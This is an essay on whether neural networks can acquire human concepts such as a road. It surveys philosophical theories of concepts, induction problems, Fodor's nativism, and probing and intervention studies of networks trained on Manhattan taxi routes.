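# Whether computers can acquire human concepts, such as the idea of a road, from data

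## What it takes to have the concept of a road

A concept lets a thinker group things as being of one kind and think about that kind. Someone who has the concept of a road can pick out roads in a landscape, wonder whether one of them reaches the coast, and complain that it needs repair. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued about what a concept consists of in people. Computer programs can now pick out roads too, after training on data such as pixels, sensor readings or sentences. Informed people still disagree about whether a program can acquire a concept through such training or can only learn to give the same answers as someone who has it.

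SAM 3, an image model from Meta, illustrates the disagreement. A user supplies a photograph and a short noun phrase, and the model marks every pixel that belongs to a matching thing. Given "road", it should outline each road in the picture. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, call the phrase a "concept prompt" and report training on 4 million different phrases. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) describes the job as "a semantic reasoning task", but Carion and colleagues write that they did not design SAM 3 for queries that require reasoning.

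On the sceptical side, *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (Mitchell, 2020) reports on a 2018 workshop of thirty researchers. They shared the intuition that AI systems lacked a humanlike understanding of what they dealt with, though Mitchell conceded that "understanding" and "meaning" are ill-defined terms. She ended by asking how representing some aspect of the world, as a thermostat represents temperature, differs from understanding it. That question is still relevant, although the systems of 2018 are long out of date. An enthusiast and a sceptic can agree that a program has outlined everything in a photograph correctly and still disagree about whether it has the idea of a road.

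### From pixels to outlines

In computation, states that people can describe as symbols change according to rules. In long addition on paper, for example, the rules concern only the shapes of the digits and their columns, so a clerk who follows them gets the right total without knowing what the figures count. A computer likewise follows rules to change electrical states that engineers treat as 0s and 1s.

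A photograph reaches a program as a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel. To train the program to find roads, people normally have to label the roads in example pictures. Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from 50 cities, includes 5,000 pictures in which human annotators gave each pixel a class. Its *Dataset Overview* lists road in a group named "flat", along with sidewalk, parking and rail track. The annotators defined road roughly as the ground on which cars usually drive, including painted markings but not kerbs.

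A neural network is a long formula made of small units. Each unit takes in some numbers x₁ to xₙ and computes

output = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the w's are weights, which set how strongly each input counts and in which direction. The bias b shifts the point at which the unit responds, and f is a simple function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. The units sit in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. In a road-finding network, the last layer gives each pixel a number p between 0 and 1, which engineers read as the probability that the pixel is road.

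Training sets the weights. The network processes a picture, and the training program compares p with the annotator's answer to compute a penalty, called the loss. For a pixel labeled "road", a common choice of loss is −ln p, which is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and about 1.61 when p is 0.2. The program uses calculus to find which way to move each weight to lower the loss, then moves each one slightly that way. It repeats this many thousands of times, without anyone writing down a rule for roads.

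TensorFlow's catalogue lists 2,975 Cityscapes pictures for training, 500 for validation (comparing versions of a network) and 1,525 for testing. A network might simply memorise the training pictures, so success on pictures that played no part in training is evidence that it has picked up something general. A large language model goes through much the same procedure with text. As Beckmann and Queloz explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), its basic task is to predict the next word or piece of a word, so the text itself contains the right answers.

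*Language and Thought* (2025) notes that a large enough network can approximate any well-behaved function. So if one such function from pixels to outlines separates roads from everything else, capacity isn't the obstacle. It is a separate question whether training on 2,975 pictures leads the network to that function or to another that gives the same outlines for those pictures.

The labels also reflect human decisions. For SAM 3, people accepted or rejected proposed outlines. AI models trained on their verdicts then took over much of the checking, while people kept correcting the hard cases. Carion and colleagues collected test answers from three experts because a phrase often leaves the boundary open. A "mirror", for example, may or may not include its frame. The Cityscapes annotators likewise had to settle by rule whether a road includes its kerb.

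### Four accounts of a concept

Concepts are the building blocks of thoughts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), and agreement runs out soon after that. (Philosophers write the concept in capitals, ROAD, to keep it apart from the word and from the roads themselves.)

The oldest account takes a concept to be a definition. *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out a version in which a definition is a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. Someone with the concept ROAD would then know the conditions for being a road and check things against them. But philosophers have found hardly any definitions that survive counterexamples, and definitions don't explain why people find apples more typical fruit than plums and classify apples faster.

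Findings of that kind, many of them from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch in the 1970s, led to the prototype account, on which a thing falls under a concept when it has enough of the typical features. For ROAD these might be long, flat, hard, grey, striped with paint and busy with cars. If each feature has a weight and the total must reach a threshold, the formula has the same form as a single unit of a neural network, so this is the account on which a machine could most easily acquire concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* describes prototypes as basically superficial and learned by simple statistical association. The standard counterexample is a dog that a surgeon has altered to look like a raccoon, which most people, including children, still consider a dog.

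They seem to be relying on a belief about what makes something a dog, whatever it looks like. This motivates the small-theory account (psychologists call it the "theory theory"), in which a concept is like a term in a scientific theory and gets its content from its role there. ROAD would get its content from its role among beliefs such as that people build roads to move vehicles between places, that the surface has to bear weight, and that an authority can close a road. The account explains the dog case well, but it has trouble explaining how two people can share a concept, since a seven-year-old and a highway engineer believe very different things about roads.

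Philosophers who distrust talk of inner representations identify a concept with an ability. On this view, the concept of a road might be the ability to tell roads from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. Critics object that this doesn't explain the processes behind the ability. The view seems to make it easier to show that a program has the concept, because abilities can be tested. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view as covering only abilities peculiar to cognitive agents, and sceptics dispute, among other things, whether a program is such an agent.

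Few psychologists now think they have to choose between prototypes, remembered examples and small theories when explaining concepts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a gradual acceptance that the same person uses all three on different occasions, even for one subject matter. Its entry therefore uses "concept" for the mental representation that refers to things in the world, and "conceptions" for the information that a thinker stores with it. If people use such a mixture, it would be odd to require a machine to fit just one of these accounts.

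### Five awkward cases

The concept ROAD is harder to acquire than CAT because a road is a physical strip, a thing for travelling on, and often a legal status as well. The legal status is hard to find in a photograph. Langland-Hassan and Davis (2022), in *A Context-Sensitive and Non-Linguistic Approach to Abstract Concepts*, ask whether anyone literally sees a senator, or only a person who happens to be one. One could also ask whether anyone literally sees a public highway, or only a physical strip that happens to be one.

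Official definitions show how much the concept of a road depends on human decisions. In the United Nations text of the 1968 convention on road traffic, a road is "the entire surface of any way or street open to public traffic". EncycloReader quotes a narrower statisticians' definition, which requires a stabilised base "other than rails or air strips" and use mainly by motor vehicles, and excludes dedicated cycle lanes. The sixth edition of Eurostat, UN and ITF's *Glossary for transport statistics* added cycle tracks to its definition of "road", though the tracks themselves had not changed.

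A deer track is a worn strip that leads somewhere, made by the deer that walk it, but almost nobody would call it a road. The treaty wording excludes it only if deer don't count as public traffic and no hikers use it. The prototype account explains this better, since the track has no hard surface and no cars. On the small-theory account, the track isn't a road because nobody made it or maintains it for vehicles.

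An ice road carries lorries across a frozen lake in winter. Its white surface may have no kerb or paint, so it is a poor match for the prototype of a road. Under the treaty it is a road if the public may drive on it, but the statisticians would have to decide whether ice is a stabilised base. A person with a modest theory of roads can easily see it as a road, because it carries vehicles from one place to another, and can understand that it will be gone in spring. The Cityscapes pictures were all taken in good weather in spring, summer and autumn, so a network trained only on them has had no examples like an ice road.

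The runway is the hardest case for the prototype account because it looks so much like a typical road. It is long, flat, hard, grey and striped, and vehicles move along it. Both official definitions exclude it, one because the public may not drive there and the other by name. Most people rule it out because they know that aircraft take off from it, which is knowledge about what the strip is for.

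A closed motorway seems to be a counterexample to these definitions. Read strictly, the treaty's phrase "open to public traffic" implies that a motorway stops being a road when the barriers go up. Yet drivers say "the road is closed", which makes sense only if it is still a road. The phrase may mean that a road is generally open. Either way, someone who has the concept of a road still classifies the closed motorway as one, no longer infers that they may drive on it, and expects it to reopen. A picture taken beyond the barriers would not show that driving there is forbidden or that the road is expected to reopen.

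In March 2025, the YouTuber and former NASA engineer Mark Rober drove a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot at a Styrofoam wall painted to look like the road ahead. According to Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall*, the car went through it at 40 mph. InsideEVs reports that a Lexus with lidar, which measures distance by laser, stopped. Tesla supporters disputed the video, as Tangermann describes in *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall*.

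The stunt is better evidence about the cars' sensors than about whether either car had the concept of a road. A good enough painting can fool a human driver, who does have the concept, so the Tesla's mistake doesn't seem to show that it lacked the concept. Nor does the Lexus's success seem to show that it had the concept, because a laser can detect an obstacle in a system with no notion of roads. A more telling test would be whether the system stops treating the painted strip as somewhere to go once it has the information that the surface is a wall.

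### Sorting, use and grasp

The awkward cases call for different kinds of competence, and it helps to separate three grades of having a concept: sorting, use and grasp.

Sorting means putting cases in the right group. Harnad writes in *There Is No Concrete* (2004) that "to categorize ... is to abstract", because the sorter has to ignore most of the differences between one road and the next and respond to what stays the same. Langland-Hassan and Davis note that researchers normally treat non-verbal sorting tasks as tests of conceptual understanding. By that standard, a network that outlines unfamiliar roads has at least part of the concept ROAD. Others require more than correct sorting. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of English speakers, who sort the sound /r/ from the sound /l/ without needing a representation of /r/ that they could use in deliberate thought.

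Using a concept means reasoning and acting with it. Many philosophers add Gareth Evans's generality constraint, which requires a thinker to be able to recombine concepts freely. For example, someone who can think that the road is closed and that the lake is frozen must also be able to think that the road is frozen. A participant at Mitchell's workshop proposed a practical test for "jump", which involves jumping on command, pointing out who else is jumping, acting out a jump with two fingers, and not hitting the ceiling. For ROAD, one might ask a system to plan a route, draw a road in sand, and slow down where children are playing on a road.

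In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models that can define a concept can also use it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. But even when a model had defined a concept correctly, it misclassified roughly 27 per cent of examples (a score of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing) and failed about 40 per cent of tasks that involved producing or editing an example. They argue that exams work on people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited range of ways. Someone who can define a haiku can nearly always recognise one, but this is not guaranteed for a machine.

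The models in that study, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, and its error rates may be a poor guide to current ones. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) also reports contrary evidence. Across four experiments, language models learned logical concepts and applied and revised them as working hypotheses, in ways that fitted human learning better than rival models with built-in logic did. The method used by Mancoridis and colleagues still applies, because it tests separately whether a model can use a concept instead of inferring this from a good definition.

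Grasping the concept of a road means having thoughts about roads and understanding that they are about roads. This is different from getting more answers right. People who think arthritis can occur in muscles are mistaken, but they are still thinking about arthritis. Beckmann and Queloz discuss criteria for saying that an internal state of a network represents something. The state must affect how the network behaves towards that thing, the network must use the state to do its task, and there must be a difference between applying it correctly and incorrectly. They argue that some language models meet these criteria and so have a functional analogue of conceptual understanding. A sceptic can accept all the measurements behind this argument and still deny that such an analogue amounts to grasping a concept.

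Having a concept may also be a matter of degree. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) criticises the philosopher Jerry Fodor for treating it as all or nothing, and proposes a graded measure from information theory. A graded measure fits sorting and use well, since a system can handle motorways better than ice roads, but it is less clear what it would mean to half grasp a concept.

### Three different denials

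"The computer has no idea of a road" can express at least three claims, and people often slide from one to another.

The learning claim is that no amount of data would give a program the concept of a road. One argument for it is that any finite set of examples fits infinitely many generalisations, so the data alone can't determine which concept is meant. Another is that images don't show a road's purpose or legal standing. Anyone who makes these arguments has to explain how children learn the concept. These arguments are also the most open to experimental testing.

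According to the meaning claim, a program might learn to sort roads and reason about them perfectly well, but its internal states would mean nothing to it. One argument for this claim, the argument from grounding, is that symbols connected only to other symbols have no connection to the things they are supposed to be about. Another is that a machine computes only under somebody's interpretation, so any meaning comes from the interpreter. Test scores can count for or against the meaning claim only given a theory of what meaning requires.

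The subject claim is that a computer contains no subject that could have the concept. Its supporters argue either that a machine registers roads, as a thermometer registers heat, without observing them as roads, or that concepts require conscious experience. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) bears on this claim. Lerchner argues that running a program can't create experience, because there is no computation until an experiencing agent has divided continuous physical processes into meaningful symbols.

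The premise, if true, also supports the meaning claim. The conclusion is about experience, and it applies to the concept of a road only if having concepts requires having experience. Someone could accept all of Lerchner's argument, reject that requirement, and credit a driving program with the concept ROAD. Someone else could see a program correctly classify the deer track, the ice road, the runway, the motorway and the wall, give up the learning claim as it applies to sorting, and consistently keep the subject claim.

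## Learning a concept from examples

Any finite set of examples fits more than one category. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman coined the word "grue" to show how serious this problem is. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence that all emeralds are green is therefore just as much evidence that all emeralds are grue, although the two generalisations predict different colours for emeralds that miners dig up after that date.

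Whether a category looks contrived depends on the vocabulary the learner starts with. "Grue" looks contrived to an English speaker because its definition includes a date, but Goodman argued that someone who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue before the date, green after it) would need a date to define "green". A similar problem arises with roads. The Cityscapes pictures all show good weather, so their labels fit the category of roads no better than a category made up of roads in good weather and frozen rivers in snow.

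W. V. Quine's example from 1960 raises a different difficulty, about what words refer to. A linguist hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean a rabbit, an undetached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. More pointing won't help, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts. A learner who took "gavagai" to mean rabbit parts would still respond correctly to every scene. Goodman's problem does affect how a learner sorts new things, since one who expects grue emeralds will eventually get the colour wrong.

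### Sixteen kinds of strip

Suppose a learner describes every strip of ground by four yes-or-no features: whether it is paved, whether it has painted lines, whether a lorry would fit on it, and whether the public may drive there. These features give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 kinds of strip. A category either includes or excludes each kind, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible categories.

A teacher now labels ten different kinds as "road" or "not road". Only 2^6 = 64 categories fit all ten labels, one for each way of labelling the other six kinds. Each of those six kinds is included in half of the 64 categories. So whatever method the learner uses, it will guess three of the six correctly on average across the 64 categories.

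*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general form. Suppose there are n kinds of thing and k possible labels, and the learner has seen the labels of m kinds. Then k^(n−m) complete labellings fit what it has seen. For any unseen kind, each possible label appears in exactly k^(n−m−1) of them. This is a basic version of the no-free-lunch theorem. As *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) states it, no classifier does better on unseen cases than random guessing when averaged over all possible distributions of the data.

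This result depends heavily on averaging over all 65,536 categories as if they were equally likely, when most of them are jumbles that no language has a word for. If every jumble really were as likely as any other, seeing the label on one strip wouldn't help a learner predict the label on the next, and children couldn't learn what a road is either. The more positive result in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) is that a learner's success outside its training data depends on how well the learner is aligned with the actual world.

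So data alone never determine a concept, whether the learner is a child or a program. Every learner needs an inductive bias, meaning something that makes it prefer some generalisations to others that fit the same data. Suppose the learner in the example considers only categories that depend on a single feature, such as "paved". Any two of these categories agree on at most 8 of the 16 kinds, so at most one can fit all ten labels. If one does, the learner can use it to classify the unseen kinds.

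A learner can fit every example and still be wrong. Suppose the teacher's category is "paved and open to the public", but none of the ten examples is a paved strip closed to the public. The rule "paved" then fits all ten labels, and a learner that adopts it will count a runway as a road. A strong bias lets a learner manage with few examples, but leads to confident mistakes when the bias doesn't suit the concept.

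### Where a network's bias comes from

The common view that a learner should prefer the simplest category that fits is less helpful than it sounds, as Ebtekar and colleagues show with a puzzle about the whole numbers from 0 to 18. A function gives 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and the question is what it gives for 0. The obvious guess is 0, because the function seems to return its input. But if the arithmetic wraps round at 19, as hours wrap round at 12, x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits all three examples, and it gives 9 for 0.

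The obvious function is one of 361 straight lines, and the cubic is one of 361 cubics that begin x³ − 4x², so family size is no reason to prefer the obvious function. Almost any preference can count as a preference for simplicity if we choose a suitable descriptive language, which is Goodman's point about "green" and "grue".

Engineers build some of the bias into a neural network. A convolutional network, for instance, applies the same weights at every position in a picture, so if it learns a pattern on the left, it also detects that pattern on the right. Ebtekar and colleagues note that newer methods have largely replaced convolutional networks and have even less built-in structure.

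The training procedure contributes as well. Achille and Soatto (2022), in *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts*, describe it, to a first approximation, as minimising

F = L + T × C

where L is the loss, C is the complexity of the solution (roughly, how much information the weights store) and T is the amount of noise in the training. With enough noise, memorising each picture separately becomes expensive, and the network does better by finding structure that many pictures share. Because training moves the weights in small steps, it also favours concepts that a network can learn in stages, each of which already lowers the loss.

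Their example is a network that learns to tell aeroplanes from cartoon characters. A lot of blue in the picture is a useful clue to an aeroplane, and simple shapes are a better one. The network needs a more sophisticated representation only for cases like an aeroplane with a cartoon character painted on it. A network learning about roads would presumably learn "grey and near the bottom of the picture" long before it learned anything connected with travel, and it might do well on its training pictures without ever learning more.

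People also shape the bias when they choose the pictures. Achille and Soatto point out that a set of pictures labelled "kitchen" could equally stand for "indoors", "furniture" or "white stuff". To rule these out, the set would need to include outdoor kitchens, and kitchens in other shapes, materials and lighting.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the counting argument also applies to a learner that tries to get its bias from experience, by noticing which kinds of generalisation worked on earlier problems, because past problems don't logically constrain the next one. The same is true of evolution. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each with a fixed function from numbers to numbers, in which a creature survives a test only if it returns the number it receives. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, every survivor returns those three numbers correctly. But if the original population contained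 all functions in equal proportions, the survivors do no better than chance on a fourth number.

Real evolution presumably didn't begin with such a population, because simple molecular machinery can compute some functions much more easily than others, and the easier functions were more common from the start. Ebtekar and colleagues build their proposal on this idea. They begin from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every possible computer program and gives more weight to shorter ones. They measure a program's length relative to the information the learner already has. Another method can beat theirs only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data.

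No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and several philosophers dispute that it is the standard for good inference. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest, on evidence they call preliminary, that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate it.

It is harder to say whether a network's bias resembles a person's. Psychologists have found that children tend to group new things by shape and to assume that animals of one kind share a hidden nature. Nobody writes either tendency into a road-finding network, so a network that has them must have acquired them indirectly. The experiments in which language models learned logical concepts much as people do suggest a partial match, at least for concepts of that type. Ebtekar and colleagues' account suggests that the match should depend on what each learner already knows. A child has usually travelled along many roads before hearing the word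 defined, while a network trained only on Cityscapes has only its labelled pictures to learn from.

### Fodor's argument against concept learning

Describing a learner as biased assumes that it already has a range of hypotheses to choose from. Jerry Fodor thought that this assumption made concept learning impossible. He argued that learning a concept differs from acquiring it through a blow on the head because a learner gets evidence about what the concept applies to. The only way he could see to use this evidence was to form a hypothesis and test it.

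Suppose someone is trying to learn the concept GREEN OR TRIANGULAR. She has to consider the hypothesis that it applies to things that are green or triangular. But anybody who can consider that hypothesis already has the concept. By testing the hypothesis, she can find out that this is the concept her teacher has in mind, but she can't acquire the concept that way.

In 1981 Fodor allowed that people might learn compound concepts by assembling them from parts. But he held that nearly all concepts with a word of their own, such as CARBURETOR, are innate, because attempts to define them in simpler terms had failed. ROAD would be innate too. By 2008 he had decided that people can't learn even compound concepts. He now thought that experience might lead to new concepts through a biological process that isn't learning.

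The argument applies to people as much as to machines, so a sceptic who uses it to show that a program can't learn ROAD has to accept that no child has ever learned it either. *The end of radical concept nativism* explains how the argument applies to neural networks. A network's architecture determines which combinations of weights are possible, and training only selects one of them, so in Fodor's sense the network's "hypotheses" were all there before it saw any pictures.

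Fodor later suggested that people first learn a prototype by ordinary means, and that brain tissue then produces a concept that locks on to the right property. A sceptic might argue that silicon can't do the second step. But Fodor said very little about how that step works, so it is hard to see why only brains should be capable of it. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, argue that the biological account is unworkable in any case.

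They also reject the charge of circularity, at least for compound concepts. Their example is a dancer who has missed the class on Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance with eight moves in sequence. She watches her classmates, forms a faulty idea of the sequence, corrects it, and watches again. Eventually she realises that she is missing only a move just before the final turn. She now has all the evidence she needs, and only then does she put together the concept of the whole sequence. Because she tested her ideas before she had that concept, the testing can't have presupposed it.

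A less confident dancer might form the complete concept and then watch once more to check it. Margolis and Laurence say that she too has learned it. Her learning can be seen as a process that includes both acquiring the concept and confirming it. This seems right, and it describes ordinary learning better than Fodor's account, which focuses on the moment when the correct hypothesis appears.

Margolis and Laurence also deny that learning has to involve hypotheses. Someone who sees a black swan for the first time can immediately form the concept BLACK SWAN. A student can get the concept of a valid argument from a teacher's explanation. A mind might contain a mechanism that tracks which properties occur together and forms a new concept when two of them regularly do. Each of these processes reliably draws on relevant information, unlike a blow on the head that happens to produce a concept. A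 network in training looks more like the tracking mechanism than like a scientist with a hypothesis, although Fodor would have said that the network was using hypotheses implicitly.

In all these examples, the learner builds a concept out of others it already has. It is harder to explain where the simplest concepts come from. Carey (2014), a developmental psychologist, answers with what she calls Quinian bootstrapping. Small children learn to recite "one, two, three, four" before the words mean much to them. They then match the first few words to sets of one, two and three things, and generalise that each further word stands for a set with one more. The words, at first only placeholders, come to stand for number concepts that, she argues, the child could not express before. This fits her view, in *Precis of the origin of concepts* (Carey, 2011), that part of a concept's role in inference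 helps determine its content.

The philosopher Georges Rey objected that a child who can reach the number concepts in this way must already have had the capacity to express them. *The end of radical concept nativism* quotes Carey's reply that this makes concept possession "unproblematic, but empty". Nobody denies that people are born with the potential for every concept they eventually have. If that potential is all that "innate" means, the claim that CARBURETOR is innate is much less interesting.

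Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the Building Blocks Model*, agree with Carey that people can learn new basic concepts, but think that bootstrapping is only one of the ways. *Radical Concept Nativism* (Laurence and Margolis, 2002) had already sketched another, for concepts such as DOG. A child notices an unfamiliar shape, sets up a new mental symbol for things of that kind, and assumes that they share a hidden nature. The symbol gradually becomes connected to dogs. Roads have no hidden nature of that sort, so the account would need some changes for ROAD, and Laurence and Margolis regard even the version for animals as a sketch.

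The graded measure of possession in *The end of radical concept nativism* offers another answer, and it applies to people and programs in the same terms. Let T be the number of bits of information needed to specify a concept, and R the number that the learner still has to get from its surroundings in order to represent it. The degree to which the learner possesses the concept is then

possession = T − R

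The paper illustrates this with word processors and *The Hobbit*, a text of about 587,000 bits. A plain word processor can produce the book only if somebody types in essentially all of it, so it hardly possesses the text. A program with one unlabelled button for each of the book's 4,850 or so sentences needs only about 36,000 bits of input to specify the order of the button presses, so it possesses about 94 per cent of the text. Both programs can display the same texts. On this measure, learning consists mostly of what Fodor treated as mere selection among existing options.

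The measure assumes that concepts are computations, which people who hold the meaning claim or the subject claim may well deny. It is still a good reply to Fodor, who accepted that thinking is computation. On his assumptions, a child and a network can both start out needing a great deal of information to represent roads and come to need very little.

### Which concepts a network can represent

Bias and training can only select from what a network can represent, and Achille and Soatto ask how much that is. They define a concept by all the data in which it could appear, which they call its "efflux". For ROAD this might be every picture of a road that any camera could ever take, far more than any dataset contains. A program encodes the concept if it outputs 1 for every input in the efflux and 0 for every other input. A learner "understands" the concept if, after finitely many examples, it settles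 permanently on such a program. This standard is very demanding, but it only requires the learner to sort inputs correctly.

Their best-known negative result concerns feed-forward networks, in which signals pass through each layer only once. They prove that no such network built from the usual operations can encode the concept of an even number. As the input number grows, the network's answer can switch between "yes" and "no" only a finite number of times. Beyond some point, the network must therefore give the same answer for every number, even though the numbers keep alternating between even and odd. More data or more weights would move that point further out but not remove it.

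Recursion, or feeding results back in as new inputs, changes this. A network can repeatedly subtract 1 from the number, flipping a switch each time, and the switch's final position shows whether the number was even. Large language models can work in a similar way, because each word they produce becomes part of the input for the next. Achille and Soatto conclude that transformers, the architecture behind most of these models, can in principle encode any computable concept, but in 2022 they doubted that existing training methods could teach transformers every such concept. In 2026, Ebtekar and colleagues observed that leading models were moving quickly towards general computation, partly through reasoning modes in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

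The negative result matters less for roads because it depends on inputs that grow without limit, while pictures can have a fixed size and a fixed range of brightness. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that, within such limits, a large enough feed-forward network can approximate the right answers as closely as one likes, but they argue that there are so many possible pictures that it is more realistic to treat the number as infinite. That is a fair point about how many of the possible pictures a learner will ever see, but it doesn't prove that a feed-forward network can't represent the difference between roads and everything else in a photograph.

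The analysis also leaves out concepts that people derive by reasoning and that never appear in data. The concept of a public highway may be one of these. The analysis does not predict how well any particular network will perform after training.

Achille and Soatto describe a learner that can learn a very wide range of concepts. It searches a list of all candidate programs and adopts the first one that fits the examples so far. The order of the list is its bias. Given enough varied examples, it will arrive at a correct program, but it takes too long to be useful in practice. Examples of only one kind may not be enough. If the learner sees only multiples of six, and "any whole number" comes before "multiple of six" in its list, it will keep "any whole number" until someone shows it a whole number that doesn't belong, because every multiple of six fits both.

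Learners also benefit from being able to choose what to look at. A fixed camera may never get the view that distinguishes two possibilities, but one that moves can. For example, a painted wall may look like a road from the front but not from the side. Achille and Soatto argue that a learner with enough control over its sensors can identify a physical object from finitely many observations. Even then, an outside observer can't be sure that it has succeeded, because the next case might always expose a mistake. Driving examiners accept the same uncertainty when they license people.

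## What trained models represent about roads and other everyday things

Researchers can observe how a neural network behaves and also record every number inside it while it runs. The numbers are unlabeled, so it takes some care to find out whether any of them relate to roads.

### Reading and changing internal states

When a network processes a picture, each layer outputs a set of numbers, called its internal state. To find out whether this state carries information about roads, a researcher runs the network on many pictures and records the state for each one, along with whether the picture contains a road. She then trains a linear probe to give a positive score when there is a road. The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, much as a single unit of a network does with its inputs. If the probe also works on new pictures, the state contains information about roads in a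 form that is easy to read.

The network may not use that information, just as an engine's hum can tell a mechanic its speed without helping to turn the wheels. Probes sometimes work fairly well even on untrained networks, so researchers need an untrained one for comparison. The result also depends on how the researcher defines the probe's target. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, mention an example from Othello, a board game in which two players place tiles on 64 squares. Probes for the tiles' actual colours give different results from probes for colours swapped according to whose turn it is, even though anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other.

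In an early test case from 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move in Othello from written records of games, and found that they could use probes to read the position of the tiles from the networks' states. Gurnee and Tegmark also used probes that year to study maps of places inside language models.

A stronger test is an intervention, in which the researcher changes the network's internal state while it is running and checks whether the output changes as she predicted. If she replaces the pattern for "road" with the pattern for "river" and a driving program stops steering onto the road, the pattern probably helped control the steering. She also has to try random changes of a similar size, because any large disturbance may alter the output.

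Both methods need access to the network's internals, which companies often keep private. Researchers can instead ask a model which of several things are most alike, and infer from many answers which features would explain them. People can answer the same questions, so researchers can compare them directly with the model. But the answers are only indirect evidence of how the model produces them.

### Learning Manhattan from directions

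Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, asked whether networks could learn the street map of Manhattan from directions alone, without being given a picture or a map. They took pickup and drop-off points from records of real taxi rides. The records don't include routes, so the researchers generated them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example named a starting point and a destination, then listed the moves between them, such as north or southwest.

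One training set contained 2.9 million shortest routes. A second contained 31 million routes, each the shortest after the researchers had randomly altered street lengths to imitate traffic. The third contained 91 million random walks. The networks had the same design as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but the researchers trained them from scratch, so they had learned only taxi moves.

The networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100 per cent of their top predicted next moves were legal, meaning that a street leaves the intersection in that direction. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places. Probes identified the taxi's current intersection correctly in 91 to 99 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for an untrained network.

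Vafa and colleagues argue that a model's ability to produce legal next moves is weak evidence that it has learned a map. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, in which play continues until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random, without keeping any record of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

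A stricter test, called compression, checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The random-walk network scored only 0.50 out of 1, and the other two scored 0.10 or less. Another stricter test checks whether the network allows different continuations after routes that lead to different intersections. The random-walk network was nearly perfect at this, while the others again did badly.

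They also drew the map that the random-walk network's routes implied. They collected routes for 6,400 pairs of places and wrote a program that kept every intersection in its true location and added a false street only when it couldn't otherwise fit a route. The resulting map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers took correct routes and corrupted them at the network's own error rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan.

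The networks also had trouble with detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's choice with a random legal move that still left a way to reach the destination. A program with the correct map would produce a valid route every time.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% valid | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
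| Shortest, with imitation traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The random-walk network's score at the highest rate of detours fell to 51 per cent when each detour was the move the network ranked lowest, instead of a random one.

The table suggests that training routes matter a great deal. A network trained only on shortest routes sees hardly any examples of what to do after a wrong turn. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in two of the Othello networks from 2023. The one trained on artificially generated games handled forced moves almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed at once.

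### A map the network could lose its place on

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal states of the random-walk network and came to a different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged the network's states when the taxi was there and subtracted the average for all intersections, which gave them one pattern per intersection. With these patterns, they could read the taxi's position at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

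They then tested whether the network uses the patterns. In each test the taxi stood at an intersection X, one move from its destination. The researchers picked another intersection T, also one move from the destination but in a different direction, and edited the state:

new state = old state + 1.5 × (pattern for T) − 1.5 × (pattern for X)

If the network relies on the encoded position, it should now output the move that leads from T to the destination, although the taxi is still at X. It did so in 93 per cent of 200 scenes, compared with none without the edit and 8 per cent when the researchers used the patterns of random intersections.

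The network encodes streets as well as intersections. When the researchers inserted the pattern for an intersection and supplied a legal move, the pattern for the correct next intersection strengthened more than any other for 76.6 per cent of the streets they tested. Another pattern encodes the direction of the destination. Without it, the taxi still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

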